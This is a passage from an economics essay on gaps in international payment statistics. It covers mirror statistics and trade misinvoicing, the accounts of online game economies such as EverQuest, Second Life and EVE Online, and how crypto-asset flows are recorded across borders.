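To test this, the working party needed figures that did not come from the owners' countries. Banks in about thirty countries reported where their depositors and borrowers lived, and the staff used these reports to estimate what each country's residents held in foreign banks. The United States had told the working party that its residents other than banks held 52.8 billion dollars in foreign banks at the end of 1983, but the foreign banks reported 167.9 billion. The US figures also understated American borrowing from those banks, at 20.6 billion against the 58.0 billion the banks reported. The staff applied 1983 interest rates to the differences and added 7.7 billion to the income that Americans had received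 and 3.7 billion to what they had paid. The same exercise for all countries added more than 20 billion, net, to the world's recorded receipts.

The evidence on shares and bonds was weaker. The staff added up several years of new issues and estimated that investors held 590 billion dollars of securities across borders, not counting banks' holdings. Countries' own returns left out about 20 per cent of these as liabilities and over 40 per cent as assets. No market data identified the missing owners. The staff assigned the income to industrial countries because people in the securities industry believed that most owners lived there, so this part of the correction may make the world totals balance without being accurate for any individual country.

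The gap in shipping had a different cause. An importing country can easily count the freight it pays to foreign ships, but the IMF's totals left out the earnings of the Soviet, Greek and Hong Kong fleets. Many countries also understated what foreign ships spent in their ports. Taylor calls the shipping adjustments tentative. A decade later, Motala still listed Greece, Hong Kong and Eastern Europe as not reporting their freight earnings, and the gap in transport had grown to 73 billion dollars.

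Some of the gap arose because countries used different rules. The United States was the only country to count exchange-rate gains and losses on its companies' foreign operations as income, which added 7 billion dollars of debits to the 1983 total. American firms also borrowed from foreign investors through subsidiaries in the Netherlands Antilles. American compilers deducted the interest payments from their companies' direct-investment income, the Antilles left the subsidiaries out of its accounts, and the lenders' countries recorded the payments as interest, if they recorded them at all.

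Only a few countries estimated the profits that companies reinvest abroad, so the working party's staff took the figures of four large investor countries and entered them, with the opposite sign, in their partners' accounts. Taylor notes that this is "plainly self-balancing". It removes the gap but supplies no evidence that the original figures were right. The European Union considered something similar in the 1990s, after a survey of businesses had replaced customs records for trade between member states. By 1995, members' reported exports to one another exceeded their reported imports by about 65 billion dollars. Under a "one flow" system, the importing country would use the exporter's figure, which would close the gap but leave no second figure to check it against.

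The working party also used the bank data to check capital flight estimates built from residuals. For individual developing countries, these estimates were much larger than the assets in the bank and securities data, but for developing countries as a group over twenty years, the two totals were close. The staff could not explain the inconsistency, and Taylor acknowledges that true foreign holdings may be larger than either bank or securities data suggest, since owners can hide behind holding companies.

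Countries still seem to record debts better than the matching assets. Gavrilovic and colleagues estimate that the world's reported foreign liabilities exceeded its reported foreign assets by 7.5 trillion dollars in 2024, when assets should have been slightly larger because monetary gold is an asset with no matching debt. National errors and omissions don't necessarily reveal this problem. According to Channel Africa's *IMF report highlights rising global trade flows but flags data gaps, imbalances* (2026), countries' financial balances, which should also cancel, added up to +549.4 billion dollars in 2024. Subtracting the current-account sum of almost 500 billion leaves only about 50 billion for all national errors and omissions together, ignoring the capital account, so they barely reflected the world current-account gap that year. This calculation is rough and its result is unstable, since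 the same subtraction for 2023 gives about −200 billion.

### Britain and America both report a surplus

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compiles Britain's trade figures, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles America's. For 2016, the ONS reported a British surplus of £22.5 billion in services trade with the United States, while the BEA reported an American surplus of £10.4 billion with Britain. Working with the BEA, ONS (2018) split the discrepancy by direction of trade. Britain recorded £14.0 billion more in services exports to the United States than the United States recorded as imports from Britain, and £18.8 billion less in imports than the United States recorded as exports. Together, the two gaps equal the sum of the two surpluses, apart from rounding.

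The offices then looked for services that only one of them counted. The largest were in finance. When a bank pays savers 2 per cent and lends at 5 per cent, part of the difference is an unstated fee. The ONS counted this fee as trade in services, while the BEA left it in income. The ONS also counted what dealers earn from the spread between buying and selling prices.

| 2016, billion pounds | UK exports to the US | UK imports from the US |
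|---|---|---|
| British figure minus American figure | +14.0 | −18.8 |
| Unstated bank fees, counted only by the ONS | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Dealers' spreads, counted only by the ONS | 2.9 | none |
| All differences of definition with an estimate | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Gap that would remain | +9.1 | −19.9 |

Treating these items alike would narrow the first gap but widen the second, because the ONS figure for imports was already lower than the BEA's. The net reduction would be £3.8 billion out of nearly £33 billion. This figure is only indicative because it relies on British estimates of what the BEA would have found.

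The two offices also defined Britain differently. The BEA included Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which the ONS treated as foreign. If an American firm sells advice to a company in Jersey, the BEA records an export to Britain and the ONS records nothing. This helps explain why American exports exceeded British imports, but it makes the opposite gap harder to explain, because the American figure for imports from Britain was lower than the British figure for exports to America even though it included the islands. Neither office had detailed enough data to measure the effect.

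The ONS concluded that most of the gap probably came from different source data. It notes that exporters of services are easier to find through business surveys than importers. If each office misses some of its own country's imports, each will tend to report a surplus, as the British and American offices both do. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect in this case. An earlier comparison of American and Canadian figures for 2010 and 2011 also found that definitions accounted for little of the gap, even though the BEA had been reconciling its records with Canada's for decades (BEA 2018).

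The disagreement has since grown. In August 2026 the ONS put the 2024 gap at £62.2 billion on British exports to the United States and £14.0 billion on imports. It classes both gaps as wholly "definitional" because the BEA still includes Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. The ONS applies that label to the entire gap with any country that draws the boundary differently, so it does not mean that the islands account for £62 billion. When the ONS compared only the types of service that both offices report consistently, the import gap fell to £3.8 billion, but the export gap was almost unchanged at £62.3 billion. About £41 billion of the export gap was in "other business services", where the ONS includes fees that financial firms charge to other companies in their own group and the BEA does not.

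Politicians can choose between the two versions. According to Asia Business Daily's *UK and US Statistics Show "US Has Trade Surplus with UK"*, citing the Financial Times, the British government preferred the American figures when negotiating with Washington because they showed an American surplus. The ONS points out that the true value may lie outside the range of the two estimates.

### Mirror statistics and false invoices

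Economists also use mirror statistics to estimate trade misinvoicing, in which a trader declares a false price to move money across a border. If an exporter sells goods for 120, declares 100 and keeps 20 abroad, errors and omissions in the exporter's country do not change, but the buyer's customs office may still see the true price.

In the usual method, the economist compares what a country declares with what its partner declares, after allowing for freight and insurance, which import values normally include and export values do not:

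hidden outflow through exports = partner's recorded imports − f × own recorded exports

hidden outflow through imports = own recorded imports − f × partner's recorded exports

The factor f is often 1.1, which allows 10 per cent for transport. With recorded exports of 100 and partner imports of 132, the first line gives 132 − 1.1 × 100 = 22. Beja's estimate of 1.5 billion dollars of false invoicing in the Philippines for 1990 is of this type.

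The strongest criticism is that honest trade also produces such gaps. UN figures in the ONS analysis show that in 2014 Britain recorded goods exports to the United States of 64.2 billion dollars, while America recorded the same trade as imports of 55.3 billion. For goods going the other way, Britain recorded imports of 58.6 billion and America recorded exports of 53.8 billion. With the freight allowance f at 1.1, the method implies that traders secretly moved about 16 billion dollars into Britain, nearly all of it by overstating exports. Without the allowance, the estimate is about 4 billion. Few people would believe the first figure, and the difference between the two comes entirely from an assumption about transport costs.

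Goods that pass through a third place also make the two records harder to compare. Hong Kong recorded exports of 7.2 billion dollars to Britain in 2014, but Britain recorded only 3.2 billion of imports from Hong Kong. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could Chinese goods that Hong Kong's traders shipped on to Britain and that British customs attributed to China. Timing can also create a gap, since a cargo that leaves in December may arrive in January. If the economist compares the records product by product, goods that the two customs offices classify differently will look like fraud in both categories.

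HMRC, Britain's tax and customs authority, found that the gap between British and American records of goods trade switched from negative to positive in 2022, most sharply for cars. A change in data collection that year may explain why the negative gap disappeared, but HMRC could not explain why a positive one replaced it.

The method also misses fraud when the buyer and seller agree on a false price and show the same invoice to both customs offices, because the records match and the estimate is zero. An estimate of misinvoicing may therefore be too high or too low, and it needs support from invoices or prices before anyone can treat it as stolen money.

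Mirror records worked much better when the working party applied them to bank deposits, because a deposit and a debt are largely the same item in both sets of books. Even so, the two sides' records could differ over which accounts to include. In 1983 Swiss banks held about 100 billion dollars in trust accounts for owners outside Switzerland and placed the money on deposit in other financial centres. Banks in those centres reported that they owed it to Swiss banks, while Switzerland left the accounts out of its reports. To make the figures agree, the IMF had to enter the deposits as assets of the Swiss banks, with a matching debt to the foreign owners.

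An agent that pays on behalf of its principal could create the same problem. If a marketplace attributes the payment to the agent and a card company attributes it to the principal, their logs will show different parties crossing the boundary, even if both recorded every payment.

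## Norrath, Second Life and EVE Online: accounts of game economies that trade with the outside

Online games with their own money are the closest existing analogue to a bounded agent economy. Each has its own markets, an operator whose computers process every transfer inside the game, and players who exchange game goods for real money, with or without the operator's permission. Economists and operators have compiled accounts for several of these games, but the accounts cover activity inside a game much better than flows across its boundary.

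### Norrath

Norrath is the setting of *EverQuest*, a game launched in March 1999 by Verant Interactive, a company held by Sony. Players control avatars, which kill monsters and sell the loot to computer-run merchants or to each other. The currency is the platinum piece. After four months in the game, the economist Castronova (2001) published its exchange rate, wage and output per head in *Virtual Worlds*. He wanted his study to be independent, so instead of asking Verant for data he used the dollar prices of game goods on auction websites and an online survey. The survey drew 3,619 responses in about 48 hours, mostly from keen players who read fan message boards. Sony had pressed eBay and Yahoo to close such auctions, but players kept trading.

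Castronova estimated the exchange rate by averaging the winning bids in 616 auctions of platinum pieces between May and September 2001. The average was $0.01072 per piece, more than the value of a yen. The price fell from $0.0133 in May to $0.0098 in September, so the average is a poor guide to any one month.

To estimate the hourly wage, he asked players how much cash and equipment each avatar owned and how many hours they had spent on it. Across 7,397 avatars, each additional hour was associated with 319 more platinum pieces of wealth, or $3.42 at $0.01072 per piece. This measures the wealth avatars kept rather than their earnings, and it would count a gift from a friend as wages. Players also had to guess what their equipment was worth, and they could not sell some of the most valuable items at all.

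To estimate output, he used 651 auctions of whole accounts. An avatar's level, from 1 to 60, measures its experience, and each extra level added about $13 to the price. He used the survey to work out how fast avatars gained levels, and concluded that together they created about $15,000 of value an hour, or $135 million a year. That came to $2,266 a head, roughly the same as in Russia.

The wage and output figures are inconsistent. About 60,000 people were in Norrath at any moment, and if each earned $3.42 an hour, they would produce about $205,000 an hour, nearly fourteen times Castronova's estimate of output. In a country's accounts, output and income should be equal. He acknowledges that accounts sold at a discount, since the buyer of a ready-made avatar can't choose its name or appearance and inherits its reputation. Typical avatars owned $1,800 to $3,000 worth of cash and equipment at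 the auction exchange rate, while most accounts sold for $500 to $1,000. That discount explains only part of the gap.

Output per head also depends on whom one counts. The $2,266 figure is based on the 60,000 people logged in at any moment, but EverQuest had some 400,000 users, and dividing by all of them gives about $340. The 60,000 is defensible as a count of full-time inhabitants, though Russia's population includes people who are asleep. Output per agent would raise the same difficulty, since an agent may exist only while it works on a task.

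Castronova estimated Norrath's foreign trade from one day of sales on one website. On 6 September 2001 the site recorded 112 completed auctions of goods and avatars, worth about $9,200, and 32 sales of currency, worth $3,700. At that pace, a year's trade would be about $4.7 million, or 3.5 per cent of output, which Castronova rounds up to "more than $5 million". He calls this an underestimate because players had many other places to trade. Yet he valued all of Norrath's output at prices from this small market, and those prices would surely have fallen if many more players had tried to sell.

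He compares these exports to tourism, because outsiders spend dollars on things that stay in Norrath. The comparison fits the goods but leaves out the money. A tourist's euros enter Italy, but the buyer's dollars went to the person who controlled the selling avatar and never entered Norrath. If a compiler treats avatars as residents and their owners as foreigners, it records a $10 sale as a $10 export credit and a $10 debit for the transfer to the owner. Norrath could export for years and acquire no foreign assets. Agents that pass their earnings straight to their principals would produce the same pattern.

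About 20 per cent of survey respondents agreed that they lived in Norrath and travelled outside it regularly. They spent 36 hours a week there, compared with 27 for the other respondents, but it is hard to establish a centre of economic interest from hours alone.

### Second Life

Linden Lab, which runs the virtual world Second Life, permitted the kind of trade that Sony tried to stop. Users make and sell virtual goods for Linden dollars, and according to Linden Lab they can buy and sell that currency for cash on an official exchange, the LindeX. Linden Lab can therefore observe the exchange rate directly, whereas Castronova had to reconstruct Norrath's from auctions.

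The company's public figures on the economy are mostly totals from its executives. *Second Life entrepreneurship is booming* (Fortune, 2007) reported the company's figure of more than $1.3 million a day in transactions between users, or about $475 million a year. *Think Second Life died?* (The Next Web, 2015) reported that the company's chief executive, Ebbe Altberg, put Second Life's "GDP" at around $500 million and said users had cashed out more than $60 million in the previous year. By the 2015 figures, users traded about eight dollars' worth of goods inside Second Life for each dollar they withdrew.

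That ratio may mislead, because the $500 million may be total sales, which count the same money each time someone spends it. If a designer sells a virtual dress for 100 and pays 60 of that to rent a virtual shop, sales come to 160. A national accountant would treat the rent as a cost of making the dress and record output of 100.

GamesBeat's more recent *Linden Lab has spent $1.3B building Second Life* puts the economy at about $650 million a year, with 10 per cent going to the company and 90 per cent to creators. It also puts total payments to creators over Second Life's history at $1.1 billion, which they would receive in under two years at 90 per cent of $650 million. The figures agree only if creators receive most of their income in Linden dollars that they spend again inside Second Life, and the $1.1 billion is what they withdrew as real money. Those withdrawals would average a little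 over $50 million a year, in line with Altberg's $60 million.

These numbers cover outflows and internal sales. To compute a balance, we would also need to know how much real money users paid for Linden dollars and how much they paid the company in fees.

Linden Lab's experience also bears on how fast a gateway should process withdrawals. When the company began paying users in real time, outsiders targeted it with fraud, and it did not catch every case quickly enough. According to modemworld.me's *An Update from Linden Lab* (2025), it has since focused on account security before returning to faster payments. Users also asked whether it would intervene after the Linden dollar rose by about 5 per cent during 2025. An operator that runs the exchange can influence the rate as well as record it, much as a central bank can.

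### The lines of EVE Online's monthly report

*EVE Online*, a game of trade and war among spaceships, has much better published accounts. The Icelandic studio CCP Games has issued a monthly economic report on it for about ten years, with charts and data files that players analyse for themselves. The currency is called ISK. The report's monetary lines fit together as

change in money supply = ISK created − ISK removed + net ISK that arrives or leaves with players.

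CCP calls the sources of new currency "faucets". The game creates ISK when it pays a bounty for killing computer-controlled enemies, or when a computer-run buyer purchases loot from a player. The faucets produced 203.6 trillion ISK in January 2026. CCP Games reported that faucet output rose by 17 per cent in March (*Monthly Economic Report*, 2026) and fell back to about February's level in April. "Sinks", such as taxes on market sales, destroy ISK. A purchase from another player is neither a faucet nor a sink, because the ISK only changes hands.

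EVE Online's money supply was about 2,500 trillion ISK at the end of 2025. It covers only active accounts, so it also changes when players quit or return. CCP publishes these changes as the "Active ISK Delta", which also includes staff changes to players' wallets. In *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (2026), the blogger Nosy Gamer calculates that the delta added 2.5 per cent to the money supply in the last quarter of 2025, when the total grew by 7.3 per cent. The other 4.8 points must have come from faucets exceeding sinks. Over the whole year, players quitting and returning reduced the money supply by 12.3 per cent of its starting level.

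A country's statisticians face the same problem when a rich resident emigrates, because the country's wealth falls although nobody has bought or sold anything. The size of the fall depends on when they stop counting the person as a resident, and in EVE that rule is uncertain. Nosy Gamer (2025), in *Changes Are Coming To EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report*, had assumed that an account became inactive after 30 days without a login, until a member of the players' council said it was 90. The largest removals in nine years came in July of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Under a 30-day rule, the players seem to have returned for a summer expansion and then lost interest. Under a 90-day rule, they must have left in April, and Nosy Gamer could think of no reason for that.

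A single company's records can disagree. In October 2025 CCP Games acknowledged in its *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) that its chart of sinks and faucets did not match its chart of the money supply, because the two used different data sources. Nosy Gamer (2025) found that a month later the sinks-and-faucets chart gave a money supply of 2,379.4 trillion ISK, while the data file gave 2,614.5 trillion. The chart implied that the money supply had shrunk by 4 per cent during the month, and the file implied that it had grown by 5.5 per cent. The difference of 235 trillion was more than the faucets created in all of January. It came from how CCP had compiled the data, not from leakage.

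The report's regional trade figures were its closest equivalent to a balance of trade, though they covered trade between parts of the game and not with the outside. For years CCP Games published each region's imports and exports, based on goods moving in ships' holds. In August 2025 CCP listed the data's flaws. The data left out goods that players moved through the "bridges" that very large ships can open, and until recently it had also left out another type of bridge. It could not separate packaged goods from assembled ships, so the chart showed "a weird mix of goods and some ships". A month later CCP dropped the import and export charts because it was retiring the data source, although it still publishes other economic figures by region. CCP's servers process all these movements, but nobody had designed the logs to record them as imports and exports. The operator of an agent marketplace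 could easily have the same problem.

### PLEX

The main legal link between EVE and the outside economy is an item called PLEX. A player buys it from CCP with real money and can sell it to other players for ISK. Whoever holds it can exchange it for subscription time or for goods in CCP's online shop.

Suppose Anna pays CCP $20 for 500 PLEX, enough for a month's subscription. She sells them to Ben for 2.3 billion ISK, and he uses them to pay for his own month. The sale moves ISK from Ben to Anna, so the ISK supply is unchanged apart from any tax on the sale. In effect, Anna has paid CCP $20 for Ben's subscription, and Ben has paid her with ISK he earned in the game.

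An external account that treats avatars as residents and CCP as an outsider would need four entries. When the PLEX arrive in the game, Anna's avatar acquires a claim on CCP worth 20 (a debit) as a transfer from her owner (a credit). When Ben uses them, his avatar imports a month of game time worth 20 (a debit) and gives up the claim (a credit). The ISK payment does not appear because it is between residents. The current account shows +20 for the transfer and −20 for the import, and the claim on CCP is back to zero.

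CCP's published accounts contain almost none of this. In *A Different Look At EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For January 2026* (2026), Nosy Gamer points out that PLEX is absent from the report's data, apart from a reference on one graph, and calculates the figures separately. This became much easier after CCP Games opened a single market for PLEX across the whole game in July 2025, since the blogger had previously needed to search markets in 60 regions. The results for January 2026 were:

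| Spending by players, January 2026 | Trillion ISK | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PLEX | 175.1 | 20.8% |
| Items related to PLEX, such as skill injectors | 132.5 | 15.8% |
| Ordinary game goods | 533.2 | 63.4% |
| Total | 840.8 | 100% |

Players traded about 38.2 million PLEX, at an average of about 4.6 million ISK each. That is enough PLEX for about 76,000 monthly subscriptions, worth about $1.5 million if a month costs $20, as in Anna's case. This total is not a measure of the month's inflow, because it may count the same PLEX several times as speculators resell them, and it omits PLEX that players buy and spend directly in the shop. Measuring the inflow would require data on CCP's own sales of PLEX for real money.

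Nosy Gamer also divides PLEX sales by the faucets and gets 86 per cent for January. This ratio compares the turnover of one market with the creation of money, and gives some indication of how much players want the things that real money buys. It does not mean that 86 per cent of new ISK left the game, since every ISK paid for PLEX went to another player.

Spending in February was 777.3 trillion ISK, 7.6 per cent below January's total. But February has three fewer days, and spending per day rose by 2.3 per cent, according to *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (Nosy Gamer, 2026). The post treats PLEX purchases as currency exchange and excludes them from the trade in goods, as an external account would.

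### Sales disguised as gifts

EVE players can turn dollars into ISK through PLEX, but CCP forbids them to turn ISK into dollars. Anyone who wants to cash out has to sell on the black market, a practice called real-money trading. CCP introduced PLEX partly to draw buyers away from this trade (Egan 2009, *EVE Online's anti RMT operation Unholy Rage bans over 6200 accounts*).

Castronova describes how such a sale worked in Norrath. The two players agreed on a price outside the game, and the buyer paid the seller in dollars. Their avatars then met, usually somewhere out of the way such as an abandoned building, and the seller's avatar handed over the goods. The table compares this with a sale of PLEX.

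| | Sale of PLEX | Forbidden sale of ISK |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the game | One player gives PLEX, the other gives ISK | The seller gives ISK and receives nothing |
| Outside the game | A player pays dollars to CCP | The buyer pays dollars to the seller |
| Total ISK | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| What CCP can see | Both payments | Only the transfer of ISK |

When Anna sells Ben a billion ISK for $5, none of the monetary lines in EVE's report changes, because the ISK only moves from one wallet to another. An external account would need the same two entries as for a sale in Norrath, but CCP's logs contain neither. Because both entries are missing, errors and omissions do not change.

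A game's internal record can offer clues to sales paid for outside the game. In an ordinary trade, both avatars give something up. When one hands over a large sum and gets nothing back, the return payment may have taken place outside the game, and a series of such transfers from one wallet to many strangers is hard to explain otherwise. A compiler who followed the rule for humanitarian aid would record each one as a transfer, and the accounts would balance without showing the sale.

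Players also make many innocent one-way transfers. They help beginners, lend money and repay it, share loot after a battle and move ISK between their own characters (the average player in Castronova's survey had 2.7 avatars). Suppose players make a million one-way transfers in a month, of which 10,000 are forbidden sales. A rule that flags 90 per cent of the sales and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the innocent transfers would flag 9,000 sales and 19,800 innocent transfers, so about two-thirds of the flagged transfers would be innocent. Sellers could also make a sale look like a trade, for example by having the buyer list a worthless item on the market at an absurd price.

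CCP has mostly looked for the people behind the transfers. According to CCP Games' *Unholy Rage*, the company spent weeks and months before its 2009 campaign monitoring ISK sellers and the groups of automated accounts that supplied them. Sellers need a constant supply of currency, and bots (programs that play the game without a human) can produce it around the clock. The company also asks players to report suspects and compares reports from different sources. Its security team explains in CCP Games' *New Year Security Update* that one bot operator, buyer or seller can lead it to an entire operation. A single confirmed sale makes the other gifts from the same wallet much more suspicious.

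Sellers have adapted by hijacking other players' accounts, partly to empty the wallets and partly to obscure where the ISK came from, according to Imperium News' *Dev Blog* (2018). PC Gamer's *CCP updates Eve Online license agreement to combat gambling* reported that CCP also shut down a gambling service, IWANTISK, and confiscated its assets after finding what it called compelling evidence of large-scale real-money trading. Gambling can disguise real-money sales because a winning bet gives an innocent reason for a large payment with nothing given in return.

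CCP's published results are mainly counts of punishments. The 2009 campaign led to more than 6,200 bans. Between 1 June 2018 and its update for the third quarter, the company banned 4,953 accounts for real-money trading, 3,388 for botting and 1,469 for hacking, according to CCP Games' *Security Update* (2018). CCP also penalises buyers. From January 2015, a first offence brought a seven-day ban and the loss of the ISK, and a second brought a permanent ban, as announced in CCP Games' *Holidays Greetings From Team Security!* (2014).

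Figures in ISK are rarer. Ten Ton Hammer's *CCP increases the fight against EVE RMT and botting* describes one Friday's action against about 105 accounts, in which CCP estimated that it seized between 1 and 3 trillion ISK and reversed about 500 billion ISK of sales. The monthly report includes confiscations in the Active ISK Delta, along with all other staff actions and the ISK of players who lost interest, so readers can't tell how much was seized.

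These ban counts do not measure how much ISK players sell illegally, since more bans may mean more sellers or better detection. Measuring the volume would require matching each payment outside the game to the transfer inside it, which was briefly possible in 2001. Castronova had found 144 completed sales on one website for one day, and Verant's servers presumably recorded a one-way transfer for most of them. His auction data could have served as mirror statistics for Verant's logs, but he had chosen not to approach the company. Only the operator can search a game's records for one-way transfers, whereas anyone can search a public blockchain for them.

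Black-market prices are the remaining outside evidence, and they are also ambiguous. The price of illegal ISK rose in 2018 just after CCP acted against sellers, but Nosy Gamer (2018) doubted that this was the whole cause. Wars inside the game can stop sellers from restocking, and Russia's attempt to block the messaging service Telegram could have disrupted both players' and bots' connections to CCP's servers.

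## Bitcoin and stablecoins: recording flows when the holder's country is unknown

Anyone can see crypto-asset transfers on a public blockchain, whereas only the game's operator can see transfers of black-market game money. A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. It records the amount and time of each transfer and the addresses of the sender and receiver, but an address is a string of characters with no name or country attached. The transfers can therefore be added up, but the ledger doesn't show which of them are between residents of different economies.

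### Two kinds of coin

BPM7 classifies crypto-assets by whether they give the holder a claim on someone. The two most popular stablecoins, USD Coin and Tether, give holders a claim on the companies that issue them, so BPM7 records them in the financial account, under currency and deposits. Bitcoin gives no such claim, so BPM7 treats it as a non-produced non-financial asset and records purchases and sales in the capital account. The IMF's *Crypto Assets Compilation Guide* (2026, consultation draft) classifies the stablecoin Djed the same way as Bitcoin, because Djed relies on an algorithm to hold its value and gives no claim on an issuer.

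Suppose Marta, who lives in Spain, pays 100 from her Spanish bank account to a seller abroad, once for bitcoin and once for a stablecoin with a foreign issuer. Her bank's foreign deposits fall by 100 each time.

| Spain's accounts | Bitcoin | Stablecoin | Either coin, if compilers see only the bank payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital balance | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign bank deposits | −100 | −100 | −100 |
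| Stablecoins held | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Financial balance | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Errors and omissions | 0 | 0 | −100 |

The stablecoin purchase exchanges one foreign asset for another and leaves every balance unchanged. If compilers miss the coins, errors and omissions are −100 in both cases, so they cannot tell from that figure which coin she bought.

The difference between bitcoin and stablecoins matters more when someone earns them. If Marta designs a website for a foreign client and takes stablecoins worth 100, Spain records exports of 100 and new foreign assets of 100, so it has lent 100 abroad. If she takes bitcoin, compilers treat the deal as barter, according to the IMF's *The Recording of Crypto Assets in Macroeconomic Statistics*. Exports of 100 and a capital-account debit of 100 cancel, so Spain has lent nothing. The international investment position also leaves out her bitcoin, so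 it would not show her loss if the price halved. The same would apply to the separate currency for agents that Tomašev and colleagues propose, unless someone inside the agent economy owed outside holders the currency's value. The IMF may reconsider the treatment if coins like Bitcoin become widely accepted as a general means of exchange.

A compiler who knew where both parties lived still could not fill in the accounts from the blockchain alone. A transfer of 100 in stablecoins may pay for an import, or it may be a gift, which is recorded as a transfer. If it is a loan, the lender exchanges the stablecoins for a claim on the borrower. A theft isn't a transaction, and the IMF puts it under other changes in the volume of assets. If both addresses belong to the same person, there is nothing to record. All of these can look alike on the ledger, which gives at most one of the two entries that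 double-entry bookkeeping needs.

Bitcoin miners, the companies that validate transactions, earn fees from users and also receive new coins. The IMF counts both as exports of computer services. In the guide's example, a miner receives 5 coins in fees from another country and 20 new coins, each worth $1,000, so its own country records exports of $25,000 and a capital-account debit of the same amount. Existing holders are treated as paying for the 20 new coins, since new coins dilute the value of old ones. Nobody knows where all these holders live, so by convention they all count as foreigners. The miner's country therefore records $20,000 of exports that probably no country records as imports. The IMF concedes that this will create asymmetries, which would add to the gap in the world current account.

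### What compilers can collect

The IMF recommends combining several sources, since each covers only part of the activity.

| Source | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' reports on licensed exchanges and custodians | Issuance, transfers and holdings | Unlicensed and decentralised platforms, and often the customer's country |
| Tax returns | Income and realised gains | Total holdings and many trades between individuals |
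| Banks' reports of cross-border payments | Value, date, currency and partner country | Direct trades between individuals and trades through accounts at foreign exchanges |
| Published accounts of issuers and exchanges | Tokens in circulation, coins held for customers | Where the holders live |
| Blockchain data from analytics firms | Transfers between addresses | The owners, and trades inside an exchange's own books |

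The largest gap is in self-custodial wallets. The owner keeps the private key, the secret code that authorises transfers, and no company holds the coins. Exchanges usually know their customers, but once a customer withdraws coins to a self-custodial wallet, the next transfer may appear only on the blockchain. The OECD's new reporting framework for tax authorities will help a little because it requires exchanges to identify their users and report transfers to and from wallets, but it does not cover transfers between two self-custodial wallets. The IMF notes that household surveys are often the only direct source on what households hold, and it has drafted survey questions. Surveys can include people whose coins no company handles, though those who hold coins to avoid tax or capital controls have good reason not to answer truthfully.

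For countries that can't yet run such surveys, the guide suggests rough substitutes. The American exchange Coinbase publishes the value of the coins it holds for customers but not where the customers live. About 83 per cent of its custody revenue comes from American clients. The IMF warns that this may differ from the share of coins Americans own, but still proposes using custody revenue as a stopgap for allocating the coins between countries. For Tether, now headquartered in El Salvador, it suggests assuming that foreigners hold nearly all the tokens. This is fairly safe because the tokens in circulation are worth far more than El Salvador's annual output, but it helps only El Salvador's compilers.

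The guide also suggests checking errors and omissions against commercial blockchain data. In Vietnam, where many people use crypto-assets, errors and omissions grew from less than $10 billion before 2022 to an average of $28 billion in 2022–24, and IMF staff thought unrecorded crypto transactions might explain part of this. Crypto could add to errors and omissions if customs recorded exports but the foreign buyers paid in stablecoins, much as Italian exporters' Zurich accounts may have done. The evidence is weaker than for Italy because the IMF does not say how much of the $28 billion it attributes to crypto.

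### Bitcoin as a vehicle

The currencies on either side of some bitcoin trades reveal that money crossed a border. On the websites LocalBitcoins and Paxful, individuals traded bitcoin with each other for ordinary currencies, and these trades did not appear on the blockchain. In *Decrypting new age international capital flows*, Graf von Luckner, Reinhart and Rogoff (2023) designed an algorithm to find "crypto vehicle transactions", in which people use Bitcoin only to exchange currencies or move money across a border. The data cover 128 million trades worth $19 billion, an average of $148 each, according to slides by Graf von Luckner and colleagues.

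Suppose a woman in Argentina wants to send $100 to her sister in Venezuela. She buys 0.00413972 bitcoin from a local seller for pesos, then sells the same amount to a buyer in Venezuela, who pays her sister in bolívars. A bitcoin divides into a hundred million units, so two trades of exactly this size within a short time are unlikely to be a coincidence. Matching the trades shows a payment from pesos to bolívars, and the currencies serve as proxies for the countries.

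Neither country's banks would report this payment, because the pesos stayed in Argentina and the bolívars in Venezuela. Argentina should record a transfer abroad and a sale of bitcoin, and Venezuela should record a transfer received and a purchase of bitcoin. If both countries miss both entries, the omission would not appear in any residual, but the matching method can still detect it.

The matching method finds only some vehicle transactions. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 45 million trades, Graf von Luckner and colleagues put their share at just over 7 per cent and called this a conservative lower bound. Roughly a fifth of these were international, or about 1.4 per cent of all trades. Trades would be hard to match if the sender split the amount, waited a few weeks or used another website for the second trade. Reuter (2025) reports in *Decrypting Crypto* that they also had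 to leave out trades in dollars, presumably because people in so many countries use them. A currency is a good guide to where someone lives only if few people elsewhere use it. Case studies of Venezuela and Argentina support the view that people use Bitcoin to receive remittances and evade capital controls.

### Guessing where a wallet is

Reuter, an economist at the IMF, estimated flows of stablecoins, most of which are tied to the dollar. He collected the full records of six blockchains, including Ethereum, with more than 12 billion transactions up to the end of 2024. He had to assign each self-custodial wallet to one of five regions.

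He needed some wallets whose region he knew or could guess. Many owners buy a readable name for their wallet, much like a web address, and he asked a language model to infer a region from each of nearly 6 million names. For example, it assigned "pijiu", Chinese for beer, to Asia and the Pacific. Most names gave no clue, but this step labelled 260,655 wallets. He labelled another 85,546 because more than 90 per cent of their dealings with exchanges were with ones that serve a single region, such as Indodax in Indonesia. Activity in the labelled wallets fell during the local night, and activity in the North American ones shifted by an hour when the clocks changed, so the labels are probably right on average.

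Reuter then trained a machine-learning model made of decision trees to predict the label from a wallet's behaviour. Its inputs were the hours when the wallet was active, whether those hours shifted with daylight saving time, which exchanges it used most, and which tokens and programs it dealt with. He applied the model to about 20 million other wallets and kept the probability of each region instead of choosing the most likely one. An exchange serves customers in many places, so he divided its flows according to the regions of the private wallets that traded with it.

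Reuter's model was right for 65 per cent of the labelled wallets he kept out of training. He compares this with 20 per cent for random guessing among five regions. But half of the labelled wallets are in Asia and the Pacific, so guessing that region every time would be right about half the time if the test wallets had the same mix. Accuracy ranged from 45.8 per cent for Africa and the Middle East to 69.8 per cent for Asia and the Pacific. The 65 per cent also measures agreement with labels that were themselves guesses. A quarter of those labels were based on the exchanges a wallet used, which are also among the model's inputs, so some labels were easier to predict.

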